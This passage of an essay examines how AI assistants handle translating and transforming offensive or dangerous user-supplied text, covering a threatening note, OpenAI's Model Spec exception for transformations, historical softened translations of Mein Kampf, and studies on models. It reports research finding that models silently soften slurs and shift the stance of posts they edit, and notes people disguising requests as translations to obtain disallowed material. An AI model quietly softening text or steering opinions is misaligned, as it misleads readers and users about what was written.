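The argument from equal footing, which requires court interpreters to render everything, favours giving the tenant a full translation unless she asks for a milder one. She is the person the slur is most likely to hurt, but the writer aimed it at her, and a private translation exposes nobody else to it.

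Her consent is incomplete because she may not have expected a slur when she asked about the note. The assistant can begin by saying plainly that the note contains a threat and an ethnic slur, and put the translation below. Research that Kennedy and Volokh cite suggests that such warnings do little to reduce distress, but a warning still lets her choose whether to read the slur, and she has more time to decide than the BBC's viewers had. If she doesn't want to read it, she can ask for a description instead.

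The BBC and Kilborn could copy an English word or shorten it, but when translating, an assistant has to choose an English slur that the writer never wrote. If it picks one that is much harsher than the original, it adds to the insult. Keeping the original word beside the translation, as with slurs that have no equivalent, reduces this risk.

The reporter needs two renderings. For her own research she needs the full translation, since she can't judge from a cleaned-up version how serious the threat is or whether "racist" is a fair description. The script is for people who didn't ask to hear the slur, so by default it should say that a slur was used instead of repeating it. For example, "the note called her by an ethnic slur and threatened to break her legs" still conveys the threat and the racism. As in Jersild's case, a journalist may have good reason to broadcast hateful words, but that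 reason has to justify the particular words that go on air.

"The N-word" works because almost every English speaker knows which word it stands for. If the slur in the note comes from a language that few viewers know, they wouldn't understand an initial, and even the full word would need an explanation. They would learn more from a description such as "a term of contempt for people from her region". In print, the newspaper could also include the original word in quotation marks for readers who know the language.

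The tenant might want the word broadcast, as the family in Bristol did. Her wish is a real reason to broadcast it, and the script should mention it so that viewers know why they are hearing the word. But her wish isn't decisive, because the slur will also reach other people whom it insults and who had no say. The reporter and her editors should decide, since they know their audience and will have to answer the complaints. An assistant can draft the line with the substitute, give the editors the full wording separately, and point out that Ofcom has criticised a broadcaster for using a slur in a similar case. If they then decide to use the word, the assistant can quote it directly in the script and attribute it to the note.

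## Whether transforming a text adds to its danger

Weapon instructions do harm only if someone follows them, unlike a slur, which can hurt anyone who reads it. Putting the instructions in quotation marks makes them no safer. If the tenant's note contains such instructions, the assistant has to consider what a translation would let people do that they couldn't have done anyway. *Added harm* is harm that would not have happened if the assistant hadn't done the task. OpenAI's rule for transformation tasks is based on the claim that this harm is usually very small.

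### What OpenAI's rule allows

OpenAI (2025) set out the rule in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, under the title "Comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content". It applies when a user supplies a text and asks the model to translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, encode or format it, or to correct its grammar. The model may then produce output that it would have to withhold if the user asked for it from scratch. The exception applies to the Model Spec's "restricted" and "sensitive" tiers, so it covers dangerous information as well as erotica.

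Several limits keep it narrow:

- The output may contain only material from the user's own input. The model may not add disallowed content or refine dangerous details.
- The model may not invent or infer missing parts of a disallowed text.
- It may not clarify or correct instructions for harmful or illegal activities.
- It may not use a link, a reference or a title to look up disallowed content. The user has to supply the text itself.
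- The exception covers information, not actions. A model that can operate a computer may not carry out a forbidden command and call the result a "translation" of it.
- The exception never applies to sexual content involving minors.

People sometimes present requests as transformation tasks to get material that an assistant's standards disallow, and these limits reduce what they can gain.

A good reason for asking doesn't widen the exception. A historian can paste in a wartime sabotage leaflet and ask for a summary, but the model refuses if asked to supply the dangerous details itself, even for research. This is harsh on historians who need those details, but the model can check whether the text is in the conversation, while it has no way to verify that a user is a historian.

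OpenAI gives two examples in which it treats a refusal as a violation. In one, a user asks how to say in German, "Is weed legal locally, and where can I get it?", and the model should simply translate the question. In the other, a user uploads an alumni directory as a PDF and asks for a table of just the names, class years and phone numbers, which the model should produce.

The question about cannabis is easy, because it contains no information about drugs and a cautious tourist might well ask it. The directory is a better test, since models should normally decline to give out private phone numbers. OpenAI tells models to assume that users have the right to share what they upload, and leaves suspected misuse to measures outside the model, such as monitoring and blocking particular requests. But neither example involves a dangerous text. Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples OpenAI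 added to the Model Spec in 2026 have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, and the same is true of these two.

The tenant's note is harder because different rules apply to different parts of it. The rule against hateful content is in the Model Spec's section on sensitive content, so the exception presumably lets a model translate the slur. The threat falls under a separate rule against facilitating illegal behaviour, which the exception doesn't override. The model should refuse if the writer says he wants the translation to frighten the tenant, but he may well get it if he pastes in the note without explanation. OpenAI tells models to assume good intentions when the intent is unclear, and never to question users to decide whether to refuse. A question would rarely stop the writer, who could lie, and it might make the tenant feel like a suspect if the tenant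 were the one asking for a translation.

Read literally, the exception also lets a model translate the weapon instructions, because dangerous information is restricted content, but other statements by OpenAI count against that reading. Its absolute ban on helping with biological or nuclear weapons still applies, and OpenAI tells models to do nothing when two rules of the highest rank conflict. When it published the February 2025 version, OpenAI also wrote that a model should never provide detailed instructions for building a bomb. The exception covers only "limited requests", which OpenAI doesn't define. A model therefore seems free to translate the threat, leave out the steps and say that it has done so.

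### When the assistant supplies the quotation

OpenAI requires a model to add commentary when it supplies hateful text itself, but not when it translates hateful text for a user. In the Model Spec's example, a user asks for an example of extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites and an explanation of why it is harmful. An acceptable answer quotes one short slogan, labels it as propaganda reproduced for educational purposes, and explains that the language dehumanises people. An unacceptable answer quotes the same slogan and adds only that it was common in the 1930s. Both answers attribute the slogan to other people, so attribution alone isn't enough.

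Added harm explains part of the difference between the two rules. A user who asks for an example doesn't have it yet, and the model chooses which slogan to provide. But adding an explanation does little to reduce that harm, since anyone can copy the slogan without it. The explanation mainly shows that the model is mentioning the slogan without endorsing it, which is less obvious when the user hasn't supplied a source text.

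Explanatory framing would add little to most translations, summaries and edits, and could get in the way. A content moderator who has 300 posts translated would have to delete an explanation from each one before using them.

The transformation rule covers only part of some requests. If a user remembers half of a propaganda slogan and wants the whole of it in English, the model can translate the half in the request, but the rule doesn't allow it to supply the rest from memory. The model could still quote the full slogan under the rule on hateful content, with the critical framing which that rule requires.

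### From "never refuse" to "limited requests"

OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in May 2024, contained a much broader exception, under which models should never refuse to transform or analyse content the user had supplied. Taken literally, this would have required a model to repair faulty weapon instructions if the user pasted them in.

In the February 2025 version, OpenAI replaced this with the present wording, including the limits on adding, inferring and correcting, and gave its reasons for the exception. The revision made the rule depend less on who supplied the text and more on what the output adds to it.

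| Version | Treatment of transformation tasks |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Never refuse to transform or analyse what the user supplies |
| February 2025 | Comply with limited requests, and add nothing disallowed |
| October 2025 | Same wording, now at the highest "root" level; an example of a framed hateful quotation appears elsewhere in the document |
| October 2026 | OpenAI reorganises the whole document around five values and announces no change to this rule |

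The rule's wording stayed the same through 2025, but its rank changed slightly. In February it was at "platform" level. OpenAI (2025) explained in the April version that developers and users could not override rules at that level, which also included the company's own system messages. By October OpenAI had separated the rules from the system messages, so even its system messages could no longer override the rule.

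OpenAI updated the Model Spec again in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update mainly concerned teenagers, questions with false premises, and honesty about what a model can do. The notes on the October 2026 revision, copied in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), mention new guidance on context, memory and oversight. Neither set of notes mentions transformation tasks, so the rule probably survives in much the same form, though both sets are brief and allow for smaller changes.

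One change in the 2026 version could affect the alumni directory. Mowshowitz found that OpenAI kept its absolute prohibitions and its ranking of instructions, but its explanation of what the highest-ranking rules are for now puts more emphasis on the risk of exposing private information. A model doesn't expose phone numbers by returning them to the person who uploaded them. Posting the finished table on a public website would expose them, but that is an action, so the exception wouldn't cover it anyway.

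All these versions describe what OpenAI wants its models to do. The company acknowledges that the models don't yet fully behave that way, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests to measure the gap.

### The argument behind the exception

OpenAI's reasons for the exception form a short argument:

1. The user already has the text.
2. Many other tools could transform it.
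3. So transforming it adds very little harm.
4. Many people have legitimate reasons to ask.
5. So the assistant should comply.

The first two premises support the third in different ways. If having the source text is as dangerous as having the rendering, then a transformation adds nothing, even if no other tool exists. And if anyone can get the same rendering elsewhere, the assistant adds nothing, even if the rendering is much more dangerous than the source. A simple formula keeps the two apart:

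added harm = *B* × (1 − *a*) × *h*

Here *B* is the number of requests from people who mean harm, *a* is the share of those people who could get a usable rendering elsewhere, and *h* is the average extra harm that one of them could do with the rendering than with the source text alone. The first premise implies that *h* is small, and the second implies that (1 − *a*) is small. Either can be enough to keep the total low, so a critic has to find cases where both premises fail, or where *h* is so large that even a few people without alternatives matter.

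### Having a text without having its content

The tenant has had the note since she found it under her door, but she can't read it, so the first premise is true of her only in the sense that she has the piece of paper. The same is true of someone who has found dangerous instructions in a language they don't know. A translation gives both of them content they didn't have.

An accurate translation is valuable to the tenant because it tells her something new. If translating a text gives an honest reader something important, it must also give a dangerous reader something. So when people need the rendering to understand the text, that need strengthens the fourth premise but weakens the first.

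How far the premise holds depends on the task.

| Task | What someone gains |
|---|---|
| Classifying a text the user can read | A label |
| Summarising it | Time, and help finding the main point |
| Turning it into a table | The ability to sort and use many entries at once |
| Correcting it | A text that works better or looks more trustworthy |
| Translating it into the user's language | The content itself, for the user |
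| Translating it out of the user's language | The content itself, for other readers |

The premise is almost completely true of classification. A moderator who asks whether a post counts as a threat has already read the threat, and a one-word answer repeats none of it. The premise also holds for a summary of a document that is only a page or two long. It's weaker for a very long document, where a summary could lead the reader straight to a passage that would otherwise have taken days to find.

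The alumni directory shows that a change of format can matter too. The person who uploads it can already look up any number in it, but a sortable table lets them message everyone who graduated in 1975. That helps someone organising a fiftieth reunion, and it would help a fraudster looking for people in their seventies. OpenAI is probably still right to allow the conversion, because a patient fraudster could copy out the entries by hand and ordinary office software can do much of the work. But this defence depends on the second premise, since the table clearly gives the user something the PDF doesn't.

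### A new audience

In the last row of the table, the user fully understands the text, but other people don't have it yet. The first premise is about what the user has, while the harm from propaganda depends on how many people read it and how they respond. For example, Mehanna's English translations of jihadist texts gave nothing new to people who could read the Arabic, but made the texts readable for people who couldn't.

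Such readers could in theory paste the original into a translation tool themselves. Few would, because they would first have to know that the text exists and want to read it. Someone who posts a fluent English version brings it to people who were never looking for it. The harm of publishing a translation therefore depends little on whether its audience has other tools. The assistant's contribution to that harm depends on whether the person who publishes the translation could have produced an equally readable version without it.

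Translation also exposes propaganda to its critics. Journalists and researchers need full translations of hateful texts to report what a movement tells its followers, which may include statements it would never make to foreigners. A softened translation would help the movement hide those statements. These uses justify translating propaganda for someone who wants to study it, although the assistant often can't tell whether the user will do that.

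A request sometimes hints at the user's purpose. A researcher wants the claims as they stand, including the dull and clumsy ones, while a user who asks for a version that will appeal to English-speaking teenagers wants something more persuasive than the source. The assistant would have to choose new arguments and slogans to write that version, so it would be writing propaganda. The rule that output must come from the user's own input does not allow this, even if the user calls the task a translation.

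### When a correction repairs the instructions

Under OpenAI's rule, a model may improve the grammar of a text but may not correct instructions for harmful activities. The two are hard to separate, because a small language error can also make the instructions wrong.

Correcting a small error can determine whether instructions work. Suppose a harmless recipe says to bake bread at 22 degrees and then leave it to cool "four 10 minutes". The temperature is almost certainly a misprint for 220. Dough won't bake at 22 degrees, so a proofreader who adds the missing zero makes the recipe usable. "Four 10 minutes" could mean "for 10 minutes" or "for 40 minutes", so even correcting the spelling requires a decision about the instructions.

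An assistant should point out a likely misprint in a bread recipe. If the instructions are dangerous, it should neither correct such an error nor point it out, because pointing it out would show the reader what to fix. A workable test is whether the change could affect what a person following the text would do. Changing a number, a unit or the order of two steps could affect this, but capitalising the first word of a sentence couldn't.

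The same problem arises in translation, though there accuracy and safety support each other. Court interpreters must keep a witness's mistakes, and a faithful translation of flawed instructions keeps the flaws. A translator who silently corrects an inconsistency makes the text both less faithful and more dangerous. Ambiguous words are harder to handle. An interpreter who can't tell which tool a witness means by *pinzas* can ask the judge, but an assistant translating instructions would have to choose a meaning, and the right choice might make useless instructions usable. The assistant can avoid this by keeping the ambiguity, or by leaving the passage out and saying so.

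Corrections can also make a harmful text more convincing without changing its content. Bad spelling is a warning sign in an email that claims to come from a bank, so a fraudster gains from having it corrected. A rule about disallowed content does little to prevent this, because a real bank might send the same sentences and nothing in them needs to be restricted or sensitive. OpenAI says that spam and scams are hard to address through a model's behaviour because they depend on how people use the output afterwards, and that it relies mainly on other safeguards. That seems reasonable for a single email, but the model has better evidence of fraud if a user asks for the same email with forty different bank names.

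An angry letter needs different treatment. In the 2026 Model Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI says that a user might later regret sending an angry email. A model can raise this, but it shouldn't act as if the user had already decided against sending it. So if a tenant asks an assistant to correct the spelling in a furious complaint to her landlord, it should do so and keep the angry tone. It can ask whether she would like to wait until tomorrow to send the letter, but it shouldn't make the letter calmer without being asked.

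### Would another tool have done it?

The second premise has become more plausible as language tools have improved. OpenAI notes that people can encode, format, spell-check and translate texts with many tools without advanced AI. That list omits summarising, paraphrasing and classifying, which the exception also covers. Simple tools do these tasks less well, so many users would otherwise turn to another AI assistant.

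The argument that refusing is pointless because a competitor's assistant would help is partly circular. If every developer reasons this way, all of their assistants help, and each developer can cite the others as its reason. Refusal by every company would achieve much more than refusal by one, which might achieve very little. The argument is not circular where people can download a capable model and run it on their own computers, because no developer can then withdraw that alternative. For routine translation between major languages, alternatives exist and a developer can fairly rely on them.

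Other tools are less dependable for some texts. Machine translation is probably worse in languages with little training data, where Meta's researchers found the most added toxicity. If an assistant handles such a language much better than other tools, its contribution is the difference in quality. The same is true of bad handwriting, heavy slang or a muffled recording. A human translator might manage all of these, but charges money, takes time and may call the police, so someone who means harm would much prefer a free tool that never reports anyone.

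Alternatives also matter less once the assistant knows that the user intends harm. A man who drives a burglar to a house can't excuse himself by saying that the burglar could have taken a taxi. OpenAI appears to accept this. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, and the model should answer because this is school geometry. In another, the user asks for the same calculation but says he wants help to build the bomb, and the model should refuse. Refusing prevents almost nothing, since any calculator would do, but OpenAI's reason is that helping would implicitly endorse the crime.

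The 2026 version may support the same view. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes minimising harm as respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. If the writer explains why he wants his threat translated, the foreseeable consequence is that the tenant will receive it, even if the writer could have used another tool.

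The added-harm argument is therefore most useful for choosing a general policy on requests whose purpose the assistant can't see. Many requests are like this. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user could be preparing for a holiday or trying to build explosives.

### Ten people in ten thousand

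A calculation with invented figures shows how much the alternatives matter. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests to translate worrying texts, and 10 of them come from people who mean harm. A "case" is one of those 10 people getting a usable translation they would not otherwise have had.

If 95% of the 10 could get a usable translation elsewhere, helping everyone adds 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 cases, or one case in every 20,000 requests. If only 20% could, helping everyone adds 10 × 0.8 = 8 cases, so the added harm is sixteen times as great even though the requests and the people are the same.

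Refusing every request would prevent those cases but fail the other 9,990 people. If none of them could get help elsewhere, the assistant would fail 19,980 honest users for each case it prevented in the first calculation, and about 1,249 in the second. Even the lower figure is a lot of people to fail if the worst likely outcome is that somebody reads an insult, but it is small if one case in a hundred would lead to a massacre.

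But honest users have alternatives too. A developer who assumes that a fraudster will find another translation tool should assume the same of a tenant. The table accounts for alternatives in both groups, again with invented figures.

| Share of harmful users with an alternative | Share of honest users with an alternative | Cases a refusal prevents | Honest users who get no translation | Honest users failed per case prevented |
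|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 0.5 | 9,990 | 19,980 |
| 20% | None | 8 | 9,990 | 1,249 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.5 | about 500 | 999 |
| 20% | 20% | 8 | 7,992 | 999 |
| 20% | 95% | 8 | about 500 | 62 |

When both groups have the same alternatives, the last column is 999 however common those alternatives are. Good alternatives mean that a refusal prevents less harm, but also that it burdens honest users less. So the existence of other tools isn't enough for the second premise to justify the exception. The premise favours helping when people who mean harm find those tools more easily than honest users do. This is plausible for the tenant, who is frightened, has until Sunday and may know of no other translator, but less plausible for a professional moderator, whose employer can buy specialised software.

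The 999 comes from assuming that only 10 requests in 10,000 are harmful, and this share surely varies with the text. Thousands of people have innocent reasons to translate an insult, but far fewer have one to translate complete, usable instructions for a weapon. If 10 out of every 100 requests for such instructions came from people who meant harm, and honest and malicious users could get the translation elsewhere equally easily, refusing would fail only 9 honest users for each harmful use it prevented. The possible harm would also be far greater. A single policy for all "worrying texts" would therefore be too strict for insults, too lax for weapon instructions, or both.

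Anthropic recommends similar reasoning in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. Claude has to weigh, among other things, how much its help adds to what is freely available, rather than rely on a special exception for supplied text. The constitution also recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send a message and choosing the best response to all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to do harm, while others are acceptable even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little harm with the result.

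The two approaches would often lead to the same response, but they can go wrong in different ways. OpenAI's exception gives a model a fairly clear instruction, which is useful for ordinary requests and makes its behaviour easier to predict, but it can also encourage the model to treat a text as safe because the user supplied it. Anthropic's approach avoids that mistake by having the model weigh the actual benefits and dangers. This requires the model to estimate figures that nobody has measured, and if it overestimates the danger, it will turn away people like the tenant.

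The calculation also leaves out a third option, which is to translate only part of the text. An assistant can translate the tenant's threat and mark where it has left out the weapon instructions. She can still give the police the original, and a person who wanted the instructions gets none of them. A marked omission burdens honest users far less than a refusal, so it can be justified at much lower levels of risk.

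Leaving out the dangerous details works less well when the honest user needs them. A chemist advising the police may have to know exactly what the note describes to judge whether the writer could have made the weapon. Such a person usually has colleagues, official translators and a legal duty to handle the material carefully, so the omission delays the investigation by a day or two but rarely makes it fail.

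### Material that harms whenever someone reproduces it

Counting cases makes sense only if the harm comes from what people do with a text. But a sexual description of a real child wrongs that child each time someone reproduces it. Another copy is unacceptable even if the person asking already has the text and could translate it with other tools.

This explains why OpenAI prohibits even transforming such content, however good the reason. The ban also covers fiction, where a copy may not wrong any real child, so it needs other justification there, such as the danger of encouraging abuse or the difficulty of telling invented descriptions from real ones. It is also harder to argue a model out of an absolute rule than out of a rule with exceptions.

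Slurs belong in a different category, although people find them offensive even in quotation, because the tenant can decide for herself to read the slur in her note. No reader can give permission on behalf of an abused child.

The ban can harm victims. Suppose a woman writes a statement about abuse she suffered as a child and wants it translated for the police in another country. OpenAI allows factual, non-graphic accounts of abuse, so a model can translate much of her statement. It can't translate graphic passages, although the police may need them to decide what crime took place. The model should mark where it has left something out and tell her that a police interpreter can translate the full statement. If it made a passage vaguer without saying so, the police might think she had written it that way.

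## Softening a text without saying so

Readers generally treat a translation as a report of what someone else wrote, so an assistant that makes part of a victim's statement vaguer without telling them gives them a false belief about what the victim said. This can happen even if every sentence in the translation is true. "He hurt me", for example, accurately describes many assaults.

Marked changes and changes that the reader asked for don't have this effect, because she knows about them.

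Changes to a user's own words are slightly different. Someone who asks an assistant to make her complaint sound more professional reads the new version before she sends it, and can accept or reject the wording. She can't check a translation this way if she doesn't know the language it's translated into.

### The case for sparing the reader

People who quietly soften a text often mean well. A woman reading a letter aloud to her dying father might skip his brother's insults, and few people would blame her. But she knows her father well enough to guess what he would want, and he can ask her about the letter later. An assistant knows far less about a stranger who pastes in a note, and it may not be able to tell whether an insult in the note is also a warning.

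A reader who wants a milder version can ask for one, and a bracketed description in place of a slur lets her decide before she reads the slur itself. Also hiding the change would spare the tenant only the knowledge that the writer hates her, which she needs to protect herself.

If readers know that assistants soften texts, they can't take harmless notes at face value either. This is a problem for another defence of softening, that it misleads nobody because everyone knows assistants are polite. Suppose an assistant turns both a threat and a friendly reminder into "Please move out by Sunday to avoid trouble". A tenant who knows about this habit can't tell which one she received, so she may worry too much about the reminder or too little about the threat.

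Quiet softening is easiest to defend when the lost word makes no difference, as with a swear word in a review of a kettle. That alteration is immaterial under the test from Masson's libel case. But the assistant has to guess how the reader will use the text, and it could mark the change with just a pair of brackets.

### *Mein Kampf* in English

A softened English version of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* appeared in October 1933, as *My Struggle* in London and *My Battle* in Boston. *The 'Mein Kampf Ramp'* (Stone, 2008) says the British edition contained less than half of the full text. The translator, E.T.S. Dugdale, had offered the publisher an existing translation, and Hitler's German publisher insisted on further cuts. In a master's thesis, *My Struggle*, Phinney (2007) argues that Hitler himself commissioned the abridgement to win British friendship. Dugdale seems more independent in Stone's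 account, having written in 1931 that English readers ought to know what the Nazis intended. In both accounts, Hitler's side helped choose what foreigners would read.

Critics disagreed about how much the cuts hid. In October 1938 the art historian Arnold Hyde complained to the *Manchester Guardian* that the English version of *Mein Kampf* had 280 pages, compared with 700 in German, and contained no sign of Germany's aggressive intentions. The Duchess of Atholl, who wrote the preface to a pamphlet on Hitler's foreign policy, alleged that the edition contained mistranslations of passages that would have disturbed English readers. *Time* magazine reported that the suppressed sections dealt with Hitler's designs on central and eastern Europe, South America and the democracies.

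Stone agrees that the cuts fell especially on foreign policy, but thinks the criticism was not entirely fair. He cites the historians James and Patience Barnes, who found that the edition whitewashed Hitler but kept his main ideas, including future expansion abroad and an eternal struggle against the Jews. Hyde therefore exaggerated. Even in 1933, the *Daily Telegraph*'s reviewer found an "appalling sincerity" in the book. A careful reader could have learned that Hitler was a fanatic who wanted a larger Germany, but much less about where he meant to expand.

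In a later printing, Hitler's *My Battle* (1937), the American publisher stated that Dugdale had "abridged and translated" the book. Readers therefore knew that something was missing, but not that the cuts concentrated on foreign policy or that Hitler's publisher had demanded some of them. They could easily have assumed that Dugdale had removed the dull parts. President Roosevelt, who could read German, wrote in his copy that the translation gave "a wholly false view" of Hitler. In February 1939 the American firm Reynal & Hitchcock published a full translation that marked the passages missing from Dugdale's, so readers without German could see what he had left out.

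Hyde thought it "far more dangerous" to have the book in this form than to have no translation, as in France, where he said Hitler had refused to authorise one. Many British readers thought they had read *Mein Kampf*, whereas French readers knew they hadn't. His argument is persuasive for people who would otherwise have looked for the full text, but less so for people who would have read nothing. It is also unclear whether the abridgement affected British policy, since the Foreign Office had translated important passages itself by 1936. Ordinary readers had less help, and they bought about 54,000 copies of the abridgement in 1938 alone.

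A translator can also soften a book without cutting any passages. In March 1939 the same British publisher issued a full translation of *Mein Kampf* by James Murphy, an Irish journalist who had worked for Goebbels' propaganda ministry. Emily Lorimer, a scholar of German who had just published a warning about Hitler's aims, checked it phrase by phrase against the original. She accepted that Murphy gave the literal meaning of almost every sentence, but thought he had lost the book's violence. She called the German "a book to rob you of sleep" and the English "a book to drop asleep over". Hitler's *Stimmvieh* ("voter cattle") became "herds of voters", and Murphy dropped a racist word that Hitler had attached to "Zulu".

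She believed that Murphy had done this deliberately to serve the Nazis. The Barneses later concluded that he wasn't a Nazi. The ministry had also cancelled the translation, and his wife had to get a surviving copy from his former secretary in Berlin before it could be published in London. He may simply have written dull English. Whatever his motive, the translation made Hitler seem calmer to readers.

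The American journalist Alan Cranston, later a senator, also changed the book drastically, but openly. According to an article in The Capitol Dome by his former aide Lorraine Tong, he and a colleague condensed it from about 270,000 words to 70,000. They published it on 10 April 1939 as a 32-page tabloid costing ten cents, and sold half a million copies in less than two weeks. His foreword said that two unabridged editions, which included the missing passages, were already on sale, but that people had to wait months to borrow one from a library. His main contribution was to make the material cheap and quick to read.

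Cranston's version was probably shorter than the abridgement it competed with, and it was selective because he wanted to alarm people. But the cover advertised "Critical Comments and Explanatory Notes", so buyers could tell the editor had his own view. Houghton Mifflin, Hitler's American publisher, sued for copyright infringement. According to The Capitol Dome, a judge halted sales on 14 July because the tabloid competed with the publisher's copyrighted book. Like libel law, copyright law was protecting someone other than the reader, in this case the publisher.

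### What language models do unasked

Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, tested whether a language model softens texts when nobody tells it to. They took 599 dictionary expressions, many of them slurs, and found 23,347 sentences on the web containing them. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, paraphrase each sentence three times, with no guidance on tone.

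Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics rated the sensitivity of 2,269 sampled sentences on a four-level scale, without knowing which were originals and which were paraphrases. A change of −1 means that a paraphrase is one level milder than its source.

| Level of the original | Paraphrases at the same level | Average change in level |
|---|---|---|
| Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
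| Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
| Taboo | 15.6% | −1.7 |

About half of the taboo sentences came back as merely informal. Inconsistent ratings would explain some of this fall, because a sentence at the top of a scale can only stay there or move down. But inconsistency alone should move about as many sentences up as down, and a statistical test showed the movement was far from balanced.

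The model softened most of the harshest sentences but openly refused only 232 of 70,041 requests, or about one in 300. Counting only refusals would miss this softening and suggest that the model handled offensive text almost without difficulty.

One source sentence greets someone with a homophobic slur and asks about the risk of HIV. Its three paraphrases begin "Hello, individual", "Hey, individual" and "Hey there". The sentence probably comes from Savage Love, an American advice column whose gay author, Dan Savage, used to have readers open their letters with that slur as a joke. If so, the paraphrases removed a joke rather than hatred, and the two that use "individual" made a friendly letter sound machine-written.

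Ferrara and colleagues attribute the softening to training that discourages harmful output. This is plausible, but they didn't compare GPT-4o-mini with a model that lacked such training. Paraphrasing also gives a model more freedom than translation does, and a user who can read the original can check the paraphrase against it.

Automatic checks would have missed much of the change. The researchers asked six open models to rate the same sentences, and three tended to give a paraphrase the same rating as its original. The best automatic method agreed with the linguists on only 55% of the sentences. Comparing texts across languages adds another source of error. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five models label Urdu posts as hateful, offensive or normal. When the models judged English translations instead, between 15.9% and 31.6% of the labels changed, depending on the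 model. A milder label on a translation is therefore weak evidence that the translator softened the text.

There is less evidence that language models soften translations. *Human, ChatGPT and DeepSeek Translation of Arabic Taboo Expressions* examines sexual and violent passages from *Woman at Point Zero*, a novel by the Egyptian feminist Nawal El Saadawi. It compares Sherif Hetata's 1983 translation with versions by ChatGPT and the Chinese model DeepSeek. On a scale that deducts points for errors, Hetata scored 99.78%, ChatGPT 98.97% and DeepSeek 98.12%. The paper gives the number of expressions as 20 in some places and 50 in others, so these scores deserve little weight.

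The paper concludes that the AI systems tend to weaken taboo language, but only one of its eight detailed examples clearly supports this. In that example, Hetata translates an insult as "slut, bitch", ChatGPT makes it milder, and DeepSeek reduces it to "You wretched woman". In another, Hetata softens the text by leaving out that a woman isn't wearing a bra. Most of the AI errors look like ordinary mistakes. DeepSeek turns a nipple into a breast "in his dream", probably because the written Arabic words for "nipple" and "his dream" differ only by two dots. ChatGPT makes one scene more violent by inventing a man who catches the narrator's lips with his teeth.

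*Netflix versus Google Translate* (Al-Darabee, Farghal and Haider, 2025) compared Arabic translations of 110 scatological terms from the film *The Wolf of Wall Street*. Netflix's subtitles understated 58% of the terms and omitted another 15%, while Google Translate understated 91% and omitted 6%. Google Translate may have learned to soften such terms from the human translations it was trained on. It may also have lacked the right Arabic slang, since only 64% of its translations were fluent.

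These results cover GPT-4o-mini, unspecified versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and Google Translate in 2025 or earlier. They show that AI systems sometimes soften text without being told to, but they're a poor guide to how often the best assistants of late 2026 do it.

### Small shifts in the same direction

A model can keep the facts in a text and still change how strongly it takes a side. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, using nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The models drafted or improved social media posts on 13 contested topics, such as abortion and gun control, with instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers subtracted the original's score from the new version's. In the main analysis they kept only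 posts that stayed on the same side, because few users would publish a post that contradicted their own view.

All nine models shifted posts in a consistent direction on most topics. Google's Gemma 3, for example, moved most posts about feminism towards support, although the sample had equal numbers of supporters and opponents. The model was probably not just making posts more forceful, since that would have moved the two sides in opposite directions.

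The shifts correlated moderately (0.41) with the opinions the models gave when asked directly. Atheism was an exception, as the models gave favourable opinions of it but tended to shift posts against it when editing. A developer who tests only a model's stated opinions could therefore miss how its edits shift a text.

A writer can read an edited post before publishing it, but may well accept one that is slightly warmer than she meant. To see how such edits might add up, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how opinions spread through a network. In each round, a person's new opinion is

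*λ* × (their starting opinion) + (1 − *λ*) × (the average opinion in the posts they read).

The number *λ* measures stubbornness, from 0 to 1. In the simplest version, an AI system edits every post and turns an opinion *x* into *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*. Here *ν* is the opinion towards which the system pulls, and the pull is stronger when *m* is smaller. If everyone is equally stubborn and exerts as much influence as they receive, the final shift in average opinion is the shift from a single edit multiplied by

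(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)).

Suppose average opinion starts at 0.5, *λ* is 0.2, *m* is 0.9 and the system pulls towards 0.8. One edit moves the average post from 0.5 to 0.53. After reading these posts, people hold an average opinion of 0.524, and the system moves their next posts from there to about 0.552. Opinion eventually settles near 0.586. The total shift of 0.086 is almost three times the shift from one edit, because the system keeps editing posts by people it has already influenced.

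The researchers also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using shifts they had measured in Gemma 3's edits. When 60% of users relied on the model for posts about abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was larger when users were less stubborn. The simulated users never notice that the posts sound alike or discount them for it, so the editing bias is better established than its effect on public opinion.

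A company's instructions can also create a bias that users don't see. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses the chatbot Grok to give context, on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok's statements supported the writer's view 35% of the time when the post supported abortion rights and most of the time when it opposed them. When the researchers removed a guideline to challenge "mainstream narratives", the difference was no longer statistically significant. Grok was commenting on the posts, not editing them, but a hidden instruction could bias an editing tool in the same way.

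Tsirtsis and colleagues think EU law is unlikely to prevent such shifts. Its duty to disclose AI-generated text applies only when whoever deploys the system is informing the public on matters of public interest. Even if a post were labelled as edited by AI, readers couldn't tell from the label which way the edit had shifted it.

### Leave, mark or delete

When an assistant improves a post, it can highlight every change until the author accepts it, as word processors do. The author can then restore "might be useful" where the assistant wrote "will transform". Highlighting doesn't work for a translation, because a reader who doesn't know the source language can't judge the changes. The assistant has to describe them or offer a choice in advance.

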